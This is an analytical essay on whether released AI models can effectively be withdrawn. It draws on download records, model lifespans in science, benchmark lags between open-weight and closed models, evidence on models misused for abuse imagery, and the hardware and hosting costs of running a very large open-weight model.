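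Nobody has measured how many people gave up when they found Runway's page missing. The 6 million downloads before the deletion can't be compared with the copies' later share of downloads, because Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and report percentages. The withdrawal may have deterred some people, as Thiel hoped, but it clearly didn't make the model hard to get.

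Hugging Face could have tried harder to keep copies out. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, suggested in 2023 that websites should recognise misused models by their digital fingerprints, as they already do with known abuse images. This would work well against exact copies but less well against adapted versions, because a file's fingerprint changes when its contents do.

Copying is also a normal part of distributing models. Volunteers and companies convert popular models into more convenient formats and post the results under their own names. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. These versions stay online when the original developer deletes its own page, even if nobody has set out to defy the developer.

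### A ban that gave people time to prepare

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. Users had made many of these models to create sexual images of women without their consent, and Civitai's payment processors had put pressure on the company. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and other users organised to save them.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, from July 2025, reports that over 5,000 models deleted from Civitai were on Hugging Face, under names that gave no hint of what they were for. The reporter found them using a list of at least 50,000 deleted models held by University of Zurich researchers, so about a tenth of the listed models were on Hugging Face. The proportion that survived was presumably higher, because hundreds of people were still looking for models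 to re-upload and some may have kept copies elsewhere.

This case supports both sides. The organisers had advance warning, software for uploading models in batches and a site that was willing to host the files, or at least hadn't noticed them, but the reporter couldn't show that most of the deleted models were available again. A model that imitates one minor celebrity may have only a handful of users, and if none of them saved it, it could be gone. Step 1 is true of popular models because many people have copies, but it may often be false of obscure ones.

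The ban probably stopped some casual users, because somebody searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't have found the copies. But that isn't much comfort to the women depicted by the surviving models, since the people most determined to humiliate a particular woman were also the most likely to know where to find the copies.

### Switching off a hosted model

Hosted models, by contrast, can be withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for anyone who wasn't an American national. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded that it would have to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful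 AI models* (2026).

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) attributes the ban to worries about cybersecurity.

The government could withdraw these models with an order to one company, then reverse its decision less than three weeks later. In the terms of Fisher's planner, it kept the option to decide again after learning more. No government could have done the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

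The case also shows the drawbacks of being able to withdraw a model. American customers lost access because of an order about foreigners, and people who had built products on the two models had no say. The order worked only because Anthropic is subject to American law and had kept the weights to itself. It ended access to those two models but not to anything competitors might already have distilled from them.

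### How quickly scientists move on

These cases are mostly about whether anyone can recall a released model. Steps 2 and 3 are about whether the model stays available and still makes a difference. One way to test these steps is to count how many people still use old models.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracks the use of 62 language models in scientific research through 108,514 papers published from 2019 to 2025 that cite them. Many papers cite a model only as background, so the study used a classifier to sort the sentences mentioning each model and counted only papers whose research used the model. About 22,500 papers qualified.

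Trišović defines two measures. Let u(τ) be the number of papers per year that use a model when it is τ years old. Then:

time to peak = the age τ* at which u(τ) is highest

lifespan = the length of the unbroken period around τ* in which u(τ) ≥ ½ u(τ*)

Suppose a model's use peaks at 100 papers a year when the model is three years old, and stays at 50 or more from age one to age five. Its time to peak is three years and its lifespan is four. Both measures are relative to the model's own peak, so a model used in a small field can have as long a lifespan as a famous one.

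Use of a typical model rises, peaks and then falls. Each year, newly released models have taken 27% less time to peak and had a 23% shorter lifespan than those released the year before. At those rates, a model released three years after another would take about 39% as long to peak and have a lifespan about 46% as long.

| Release year | Models | Average age at peak use | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
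| 2019 | 13 | 4.0 years | 7 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 years | 6 |
| 2021 | 6 | 2.9 years | 5 |
| 2022 | 14 | 2.0 years | 4 |
| 2023 | 19 | 1.5 years | 3 |

The last column is a reason for caution, because nobody can yet observe a model from 2023 reaching its peak at the age of four. The newest models could therefore look short-lived partly because they are new. Trišović leaves out models whose use is still rising, but there were only three, so leaving them out probably doesn't explain most of the trend. The trend is still clear in a stricter test that includes only models old enough to provide at least four years of data. However, the yearly reduction in time to peak falls from 27% to about 18% in that test, so the exact speed of the trend is uncertain.

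The year of a model's release predicted its lifespan much better than its size, its design or whether its weights were open. But 53 of the 55 models compared were open, so the study provides little evidence on whether they stay in use longer than closed models, as might be expected when nobody can switch them off. It does describe open-weight models well, and most of them lose users even though nobody has withdrawn them.

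Some models stay in use much longer. In 2025 researchers were still using OpenAI's GPT-2 at 78% of its peak rate and RoBERTa at 79%, though both were released in 2019. These models are tiny by current standards, but researchers may keep using them because they are good enough for simple jobs such as sorting text, or to compare new results with old ones. The ten most durable models in the study were all general models that other people could adapt, rather than ones already specialised.

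Citations are an imperfect measure of use, as Trišović acknowledges. Once a model becomes a standard part of a larger program, scientists may use it without citing it, which makes old models look less used than they are. The classifier also missed many sentences that described real use, but this affects the height of a curve more than its shape. Papers appear months or years after the work they describe, so use probably peaks earlier than the table shows.

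A bigger problem for the foreclosure argument is that scientists are unusual users. They have good reason to switch to the newest model, since reviewers may ask why they didn't. Criminals don't face peer review, and they don't publish which software they used.

Trišović's main worry is that if a company retires a hosted model, other scientists may be unable to repeat experiments that relied on it. Anyone who has saved an open-weight model can run it indefinitely, which lets scientists check results obtained with it but also makes a dangerous model impossible to recall.

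### What downloads can't tell us

Download figures cover far more people than citations do. Longpre and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's own records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, but the rest made up 97.6% of all downloads.

Longpre and colleagues think download counts overstate the popularity of old models. Models from before 2023 receive a disproportionate number of downloads, but old software often downloads a model automatically without anybody using it. For instance, every time developers test vLLM, a program for running language models, the test automatically downloads a small version of Meta's OPT from 2022 and adds to that model's count.

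To avoid counting this sort of thing, most of their analysis includes a download only if it happens within a year of the model's creation. That is sensible for learning which new models people like, but it can't show whether people stop using old ones, because it excludes nearly all the evidence either way.

The filter also doesn't remove all the old models, because it goes by when a model's Hugging Face page was created, so a new copy of an old model counts as new. That is how Stable Diffusion 1.5 could come second in a ranking of the past year's releases. Software that used to fetch it from Runway's page presumably now fetches it from one of the copies, and some unknown part of the 3.5% must come from programs like that. Runway's original page isn't in the data because Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their records.

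Download counts can also understate use. Someone who saved a model in 2022 and has run it every day since counts as one download. This matters most for people who want privacy, since they have good reason to keep a model on their own computer and never return to the site.

Despite these problems, the records suggest that people's tastes change quickly. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. By 2025 they had fallen far behind, and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, had 14% of downloads of recent models. However, the median size of downloaded models rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, while the average rose from 827 million to about 20 billion because some users moved to very large models. Longpre and colleagues attribute the gap between the median and the average to limited hardware. Another possible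 reason is that small models are enough for many people's purposes.

A different way to measure a model's influence is to count how many people build on it. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed a formula from research on scientific citations to describe the number of fine-tuned versions that exist t months after a model's release:

c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

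Here λ measures how attractive the model is compared with others, μ how soon interest arrives and σ how spread out it is over time. The function Φ rises from 0 towards 1 over time, so the total eventually levels off at e^λ − 1. The formula fitted most models reasonably well, but a minority had sudden jumps that it couldn't describe. The formula also assumes that interest in every model will run out, so a good fit is only weak evidence that it does.

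They also found that just 52 of 4,121 models accounted for 80% of all the fine-tuned versions, and 249 of about 714,000 accounted for 80% of downloads. Most released models are therefore little used from the start, so it makes almost no practical difference whether they could be recalled. A government worried about popular models would need to watch a few hundred, but it couldn't assume that the most dangerous models were among the most popular.

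### Old models and abuse imagery

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse provide the strongest evidence that old models continue to matter. The capability needed to produce them does not rise over time, and organisations that fight this crime have tried to find out which models offenders use.

At the end of 2023, the Stanford report called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular model for making explicit images, although it was 14 months old and newer versions existed. In November 2024, two years after the model's release and a few months after Runway deleted it, Thorn reported that models based on it were still the most popular way to produce AI-generated abuse imagery in the dark-web communities Thorn studied.

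Offenders apparently kept using the old model because it was better for producing this material than its official successors. Stability AI had filtered the training data for the later versions, which made it much harder to produce the material with them. New models can be expected to displace old ones only if they are better at what the user wants to do, so a developer that makes its new model safer gives people who want to misuse it a reason to keep the old one.

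The old model may also have become better at producing realistic images. Thorn found that 66% of the AI-generated abuse images in its sample looked photorealistic in mid-2023, and 82.8% did in a later update. Stable Diffusion 1.5's original file hadn't changed, but hobbyists had kept adapting it. Thorn doesn't give separate figures for each model, so some of the improvement may have come from other models. Still, this is a plausible example of an old model becoming more dangerous after its release, which was only a theoretical possibility earlier. Thorn also found that AI images made up only around 1% of the abuse files in these communities.

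More recent evidence is less clear about old models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, published *Harm without limits* in 2026. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

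The charity says offenders prefer open-weight models and generally avoid hosted ones because they fear a company could identify them. Some offender forums ban people who try to use hosted models. This supports the concern about open weights in general, but the charity doesn't say which models or versions the offenders were using.

Offenders very probably made most of the realistic videos with models or software newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was designed to make still images. The first fully synthetic videos that the charity's analysts saw, in early 2024, were jerky and unconvincing, and realistic video became common only in 2025. The charity expects offenders to benefit from advances that appear first in hosted models. The still images have also become more varied and more like amateur photographs, which could be due to new models or to better adaptations of old ones.

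The evidence shows heavy misuse of an old model for at least two years, followed by a rapid increase in a kind of material that the model probably couldn't have produced. Some offenders may well have still been relying on models from 2022 in 2025, but nobody seems to have published figures that show whether they were.

The charity undercounts AI-generated images, because its analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or the data in the file indicates that it is. They will miss more as the images improve. The percentage increase in videos, over 26,000%, means little because the starting number was so low. But finding thousands of realistic videos one year after finding 13 of any quality is hard to explain without a real increase.

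### Why harm can outlast popularity

A model can become obsolete by ordinary measures while the harm done with it stays the same. Suppose that a million people use an image model and a thousand of them use it to make abuse imagery. Better models then appear, and all but 10,000 users leave. If the thousand offenders are among those who stayed, the model's popularity has fallen by 99% but the harm hasn't fallen at all.

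The figures are invented, but the records give reasons to expect something like this. Ordinary users want the best pictures and don't mind using a company's website, while offenders want privacy, no filters and the adaptations that other offenders have already made. An old model may be better on all three counts. This case is in the "benefits only" row of the earlier table on irreversibility.

Offenders might instead move to a newer open-weight model, as the videos suggest many have. Use of the old model would then fall, as critics of the foreclosure claim expect, but the newer model would do more harm and the number of victims would keep rising. The fall would not be evidence that capabilities stop mattering, because offenders would have switched to a more capable model.

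Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 after 22 months, when its adaptations had spread widely. If offenders later moved to other models, even a recall that destroyed every copy in the world would have prevented less harm the later it came. It would have prevented the most harm in the first year or two, when the model was the best one available for their purpose and had no obvious replacement.

An AI-generated abuse image of a real child can keep circulating long after everyone has stopped using the model that made it. Images of real abuse already circulate this way. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which the Internet Watch Foundation cites, two thirds of survivors named the endless circulation of their images as a central source of their trauma.

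## Benchmark measurements: how fast released models fall behind

The number of people using an old model is only a rough guide to how far it has fallen behind, because people sometimes abandon good models and keep bad ones. Benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers give to many models, measure the gap more directly. They matter most for relative-advantage harms, because an attacker with an old model has an edge only over people who have nothing better.

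### How to measure a lag

The lag is the time it takes an open-weight model to reach a score that a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights) has already reached. For a score s:

lag(s) = date an open-weight model first reached s − date a closed model first reached s

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its scores 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025.

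The time it took to catch up is slightly different from how far behind the best open-weight model is on a given day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks at Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its score hadn't changed, but 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The gap grows each day until a better one comes out and then shrinks suddenly, so an estimate depends partly on its date.

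The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so people can compare models from different years. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

### Estimates from three months to ten

Epoch AI has estimated the lag twice using its general index. Barry used a separate Epoch AI index for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The people who run the coding benchmark WeirdML compared results from 17 benchmarks in a 2026 analysis, *How far behind are open models?*. Eight of the 17 were private, meaning the public can't download the questions.

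| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
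| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index from the firm Artificial Analysis | 3 months |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag differ most between public and private benchmarks. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by failing to remove them from the training data, which makes the model look better than it is. The WeirdML team suspects that developers of open-weight models do this more, and Epoch AI also thinks they probably tune their models more aggressively to public tests. If so, the gap on real work may be even larger than the gap on private benchmarks, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks those benchmarks contain.

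Other biases can make the lag look longer than it is. People who run private benchmarks often test open-weight models through outside hosting companies, to keep their questions away from the developers, and these companies sometimes run the models slightly badly. OpenAI paid for one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems, which could make closed models look better. The true lag may therefore be shorter than 8 to 10 months, but it is probably longer than 4 to 6.

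The WeirdML team's method also produces longer lags because it counts every old gap that a new model closes. When Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, it passed one score that a closed model had reached about ten months earlier. That gap went into the average as ten months, even though Kimi K2.5 itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. It also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few such networks and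 can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

It isn't clear whether open-weight models are catching up. They seem to have narrowed the gap on hacking, since AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, and the WeirdML team found that the gap had been growing since DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI had found no gap for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, because Meta's Llama 3.1 was about level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

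Extrapolating from a short trend can easily mislead. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the lags on one popular index and projected that the gap would close on that date. He didn't trust the result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka found a gap of 93 days on a related index from the same firm.

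All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between open-weight models and the true frontier is larger than any of these estimates. Most people also can't run the best open-weight models at home, and the models they can run reach similar capabilities later.

### Why eight points is not seven months

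Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At that rate, 8 points should take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that one model has caught up with another. Index scores are uncertain because they depend on which benchmarks people happened to run on each model, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results. If an open-weight model beats a closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in May, with a plausible range from about 148 to 159, so it could count as level with closed models that scored a few points higher.

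The 8-point figure includes no such allowance. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The remaining month probably comes from the recent pace of progress. The long-run average is 14 points a year, but the frontier moves in jumps, and several big ones came between November 2025 and April 2026. The frontier rose 8 points in only four or five months, ending with the release of GPT-5.5 Pro in late April.

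Most people who ask about the lag want to know how long ago the best closed model was no better than today's best open-weight one, so six months is a better answer than four. The four-month figure is a more cautious measure of how long ago the best closed model was not clearly better.

### One, two and three years after release

Suppose that a developer publishes a model's weights today, 8 points behind the frontier, and that the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year. After t years, the gap will be

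gap = 8 + 14t

which is 22 points after one year, 36 after two and 50 after three. Some models are old enough to check this against. The first three rows of the table use the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, and compare each model with the best closed model on each anniversary of its release.

| Model | Gap at release | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
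| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 13 | 16 | 34 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 1 | 19 | 34 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3 | 15 | – | – |
| Model released today, if the trend holds | 8 | 22 | 36 | 50 |

Llama 2 lost little ground in its first year because the frontier was then rising by only about 6 points a year. Since then, all three models have fallen behind at roughly the rate the trend implies. This is the performance effect, and it is large. Fifty points is about the gap between the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026.

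Points on an index are hard to picture, so it helps to use the length of task a model can finish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months on this measure, and that the length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore finish tasks about

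2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If that doubling continued, the best closed models would manage tasks about 8 times as long as today's best open-weight model after one year, 36 times after two years and 160 times after three.

The gap could also grow faster than this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. The 14-point trend predicted about 168 by then, so the frontier was roughly five months ahead of the trend. One model isn't enough to establish a new trend, but if progress has sped up, models released now will become outdated sooner than Llama 2 did.

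### Behind, but no less capable

Llama 2 can still do everything it could do in July 2023. It is 49 points behind only because other models improved. Kimi K3.1 Pro "lost" 29 days in November for the same reason.

A model's lag is therefore a poor guide to what people can do with it. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released in the summer of 2026, which isn't a huge difference. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion a year in revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the newer models were clearly much more useful, mainly because they were more capable rather than because they were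 closer to the frontier.

Hacking is similar. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, told CyberScoop that it matters less whether such models are catching up than whether they have crossed "a certain threshold" where they are worth using at their price.

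Both descriptions of GLM-5.2 can be true. The gap matters more to a bank that has already searched its own software with a stronger model, while the threshold matters more to a shop that never updates its software.

Freely available hacking ability also keeps rising even when the lag stays the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has "broadly held" since July. But the best open-weight model now performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. In the spring of 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and in July AISI was unsure whether open-weight models would repeat them.

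### Models that get better after release

People can also improve a released model by training it further, letting it work longer on each problem, or giving it better tools and instructions. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques like these in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They compared very different techniques by asking how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

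Several developers have since published improved versions of their own open-weight models within a few months. The table gives the gains in Epoch AI's scores, and the last column shows how long each gain would take at 14 points a year.

| Model | First version | Later version | Gain | Equivalent frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 (December 2024) | 137.1 (March 2025) | 4.0 | 3.4 months |
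| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 (January 2025) | 142.0 (May 2025) | 2.3 | 1.9 months |
| Qwen3-235B | 139.6 (April 2025) | 144.8 (July 2025) | 5.1 | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 (April 2026) | 155.2 (August 2026) | 5.9 | 5.1 months |

Only the last two gains are clearly bigger than the uncertainty in the scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from more than 12 points behind the frontier in April to about 7 behind in August, because the frontier hardly moved in those months. But further training doesn't always help. A second updated version of Qwen3, which Alibaba released in July 2025 and designed to answer without long reasoning, scored slightly lower than the April model.

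Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that all the gains came from later stages of training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai therefore had a better model two months after GLM-5.2 without repeating the first and usually most expensive stage. GLM-5.3 became the top open-weight model on the cybersecurity index that Barry used.

The companies that made these models did this work with their own staff and chips, and published the results as new files. Anyone with the original weights may try the same thing, perhaps by distilling a stronger model, but most would do it less well. The hobbyists who adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 show that outsiders can sometimes achieve a lot. All the gains in the table came within five months of release, so they are poor evidence about how much today's techniques could add to a model from 2023.

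Giving a model more time to work requires no training at all. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks. With a limit of two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks that take a person 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it could manage tasks of 10.5 hours. The study found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so allowing five times as many tokens was worth

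log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. GPT-5.3 Codex is a hosted model, and OpenAI can limit how long customers run it. Nobody can set such a limit on a model that somebody has downloaded, although the owner still has to pay for the computing.

The effect of better tools and instructions is harder to measure, partly because most testers don't look for the best ones. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker who spends weeks learning to use one model might do better than a laboratory that has to test dozens.

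These improvements slow a model's relative decline but probably don't stop it. A gain of 5 points would leave our model 17 points behind after a year instead of 22, and it would fall another 5 points behind in about four months. For harms that require a fixed level of capability, though, even a small improvement can be dangerous. If a harmful task required a score of 152, the April 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro would be too weak for it, but the August version would be strong enough.

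## Cost measurements: dependence on scarce compute

Step 2 of the foreclosure argument depends on the assumption that people who have a model's weights can use them. This is nearly always true of small models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for instance, runs on an ordinary gaming computer. But the best open-weight models are now so large that someone could store a copy on a hard drive and still be unable to run it at home. If the machines that can run these models stay scarce, whoever controls the machines also controls the capability, even though nobody can recall the released weights.

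### The smallest machine that runs Kimi K3

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July 2026, is a demanding test because it was the largest open-weight model anyone had released. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and the *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion as active at any moment. Most layers contain 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and only 16 of them process each token. This makes K3 faster, but all the weights still have to be ready in memory because the next token may need a different 16.

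Two companies that rent out computers, Runpod and Hyperstack, measured Moonshot's files at 1,560.94 gigabytes, or about 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot stored most of the weights in four bits each, which is half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The rest comes from parts of the network that Moonshot stored more precisely, and from extra numbers needed to decode the four-bit weights.

NVIDIA's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 2,304, enough for the model's weights and the conversations it is processing. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes, 25 too few. The instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3* therefore specify at least eight chips of the B300 generation, or eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many customers efficiently.

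Older chips also work if there are enough of them. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 NVIDIA H100s, which date from 2022 and aren't on the official list.

A server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. Exxact, an American supplier, listed one at $413,237 before tax in October 2025. Scan's *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System* listed NVIDIA's own version at £539,999.99 in June 2026, with orders open but no delivery date. Renting is much easier. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a similar server from $40,228 a month, and Runpod charges by the second.

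| Way to run the full model | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buy a server with eight B300s (Exxact) | $413,237 |
| Rent one by the month (DataPacket) | $40,228 a month |
| Rent one by the hour (Runpod) | $71.92 an hour |
| Rent 32 H100s by the hour (Hyperstack) | $64 an hour |

Runpod tells customers to allow about an hour to download the weights and start the model. Someone who wanted to use K3 for four hours without an AI company monitoring them would therefore pay for five hours, or about $360. That is enough to deter a curious teenager, but a criminal gang could afford it.

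Scarce compute limits how much people can use K3 more than which tasks they can use it for. On one server, Runpod's setup handles 16 conversations at once, each up to 128,000 tokens long. A criminal running a thousand copies of K3 to attack different companies would need about 63 such servers, at a total of roughly $4,500 an hour. Someone who needed a good answer to one dangerous question would need a single server for an evening. Scarce compute therefore protects better against harms that depend on scale than against fixed-capability harms, many of which don't depend on it.

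### Squeezing K3 onto a desk

People can also shrink the model. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* describes two compressed versions, of 861 and 594 gigabytes. The smaller one can run on an Apple Mac Studio desktop connected to a second machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth reports a "top-1 accuracy" of about 90% for the larger version and 79% for the smaller. This presumably measures how often the compressed model's first choice of next token matches the original's. If so, the smaller version's first choice differs about one time in five, which may not matter in a short answer but could ruin a long piece of work.

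One hobbyist went further and deleted 256 of the 896 experts in each layer, choosing those the model hardly used for English text and code. The result, on Hugging Face as *Kimi-K3-REAP640-IQ1_S-GGUF*, takes up 441 gigabytes and fits on a single Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which Apple launched in 2025 at roughly $10,000. The smaller model has lost most of its ability in Chinese and Japanese, but the hobbyist reports that it can still complete real programming jobs.

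Nobody seems to have tested how much of K3's most dangerous knowledge remains after this treatment. Still, the price of the cheapest machine that can run some version of K3 fell from over $400,000 to about $10,000 within months of the release, and the hobbyist didn't need Moonshot's help.

### Using K3 through a hosting company

Most people who use K3 never download it. They pay Moonshot or another company that hosts it. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, so asking K3 to read a 100,000-token report and produce 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs

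(0.1 × $3) + (0.01 × $15) = $0.45

Hosting is so much cheaper than renting a server because customers share the machine. To produce a token, the chips must read the weights they need from memory, and one read can serve many conversations at once. A lone user pays for the whole server but uses only a small part of its capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* estimates that a large cloud company with its own B300s could serve K3 for $0.12 per million tokens at one common speed, or $0.048 with AMD's chips. These figures cover all the tokens in a simulation of AI agents at work. Most of these tokens are probably repeated input, which costs little to process, so hosts' profits on the $15 output price are smaller than they look.

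Other companies can also sell access to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Umans, the hosting company that published *Kimi K3 from day zero*, offered the model on the day the weights came out, without any agreement with Moonshot. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists the same prices as Moonshot's, or half as much for customers who can wait overnight. If Moonshot closed, its customers could move to another host.

Governments can regulate hosting companies, which have offices, bank accounts and customer records. Regulators could require these companies to block dangerous requests, check who their customers are, or stop offering a model. This would put most users of an open-weight model in nearly the same position as users of a closed one.

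Moonshot already requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with it before using K3 commercially. Under K3's licence, posted on its Hugging Face page, this applies if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Companies that only use K3 internally don't need an agreement. The rule is presumably about money rather than safety, but a rule like this gives a developer some influence over large hosts after it has published the weights.

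These rules wouldn't apply to someone running K3 on their own server. They would also be harder to enforce against companies like Runpod, which rent out a whole machine and let customers choose the software. A government could make such companies verify the identity of anyone renting eight B300s, but a customer could go to a company in another country. The people most likely to misuse a model have the most reason to get around the rules, like the offenders who avoid hosted image models.

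Hosts also drop old models for commercial reasons. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* says the company plans to retire all its K2 models, K3's predecessors, from its own service by the end of December 2026. The weights are public, so other companies can keep hosting them, but only while enough customers want them. Once no company hosts a model, anyone who still wants it has to rent or buy a whole machine. A large model can therefore become more expensive to use as it ages, though most of its former users will have found something better and cheaper.

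### How fast the price falls

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly AI of a given quality gets cheaper. It used archived pages from a comparison site to find each model's lowest price at different dates between April 2024 and October 2025, then multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens the model used to complete a benchmark. The token count matters because reasoning models are often cheap per token but use a great many tokens.

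Their basic equation is

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

where t is time and logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where a single point is harder to gain. The number they wanted is β₂, which measures how fast the price changes when the score stays the same.

They found that, among models that offered the best value when they came out, the price fell between fivefold and tenfold a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. When they included all models, the fall was almost a factor of two smaller. For software engineering they had only 21 prices from 19 models, too few to show that prices had fallen.

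Prices also fell faster for strong models than for weak ones, by 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores and only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. This may be because developers have more ways to make a strong model cheaper, such as distilling it or using more experts in a mixture-of-experts design. Competition could also explain some of the difference, since a company alone at the frontier can charge high prices until a rival arrives.

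To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone may host these models, so nobody can charge much more than the cost of the chips. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

Most of this progress doesn't make an existing file any cheaper to run. It comes from newer, smaller models that get the same scores, which is the access effect again, but for inference. K3 will always have 2.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI has estimated that computing power per dollar improves by about 30% a year, and at that rate a server able to run K3 would cost

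$71.92 ÷ 1.3³ ≈ $33 an hour

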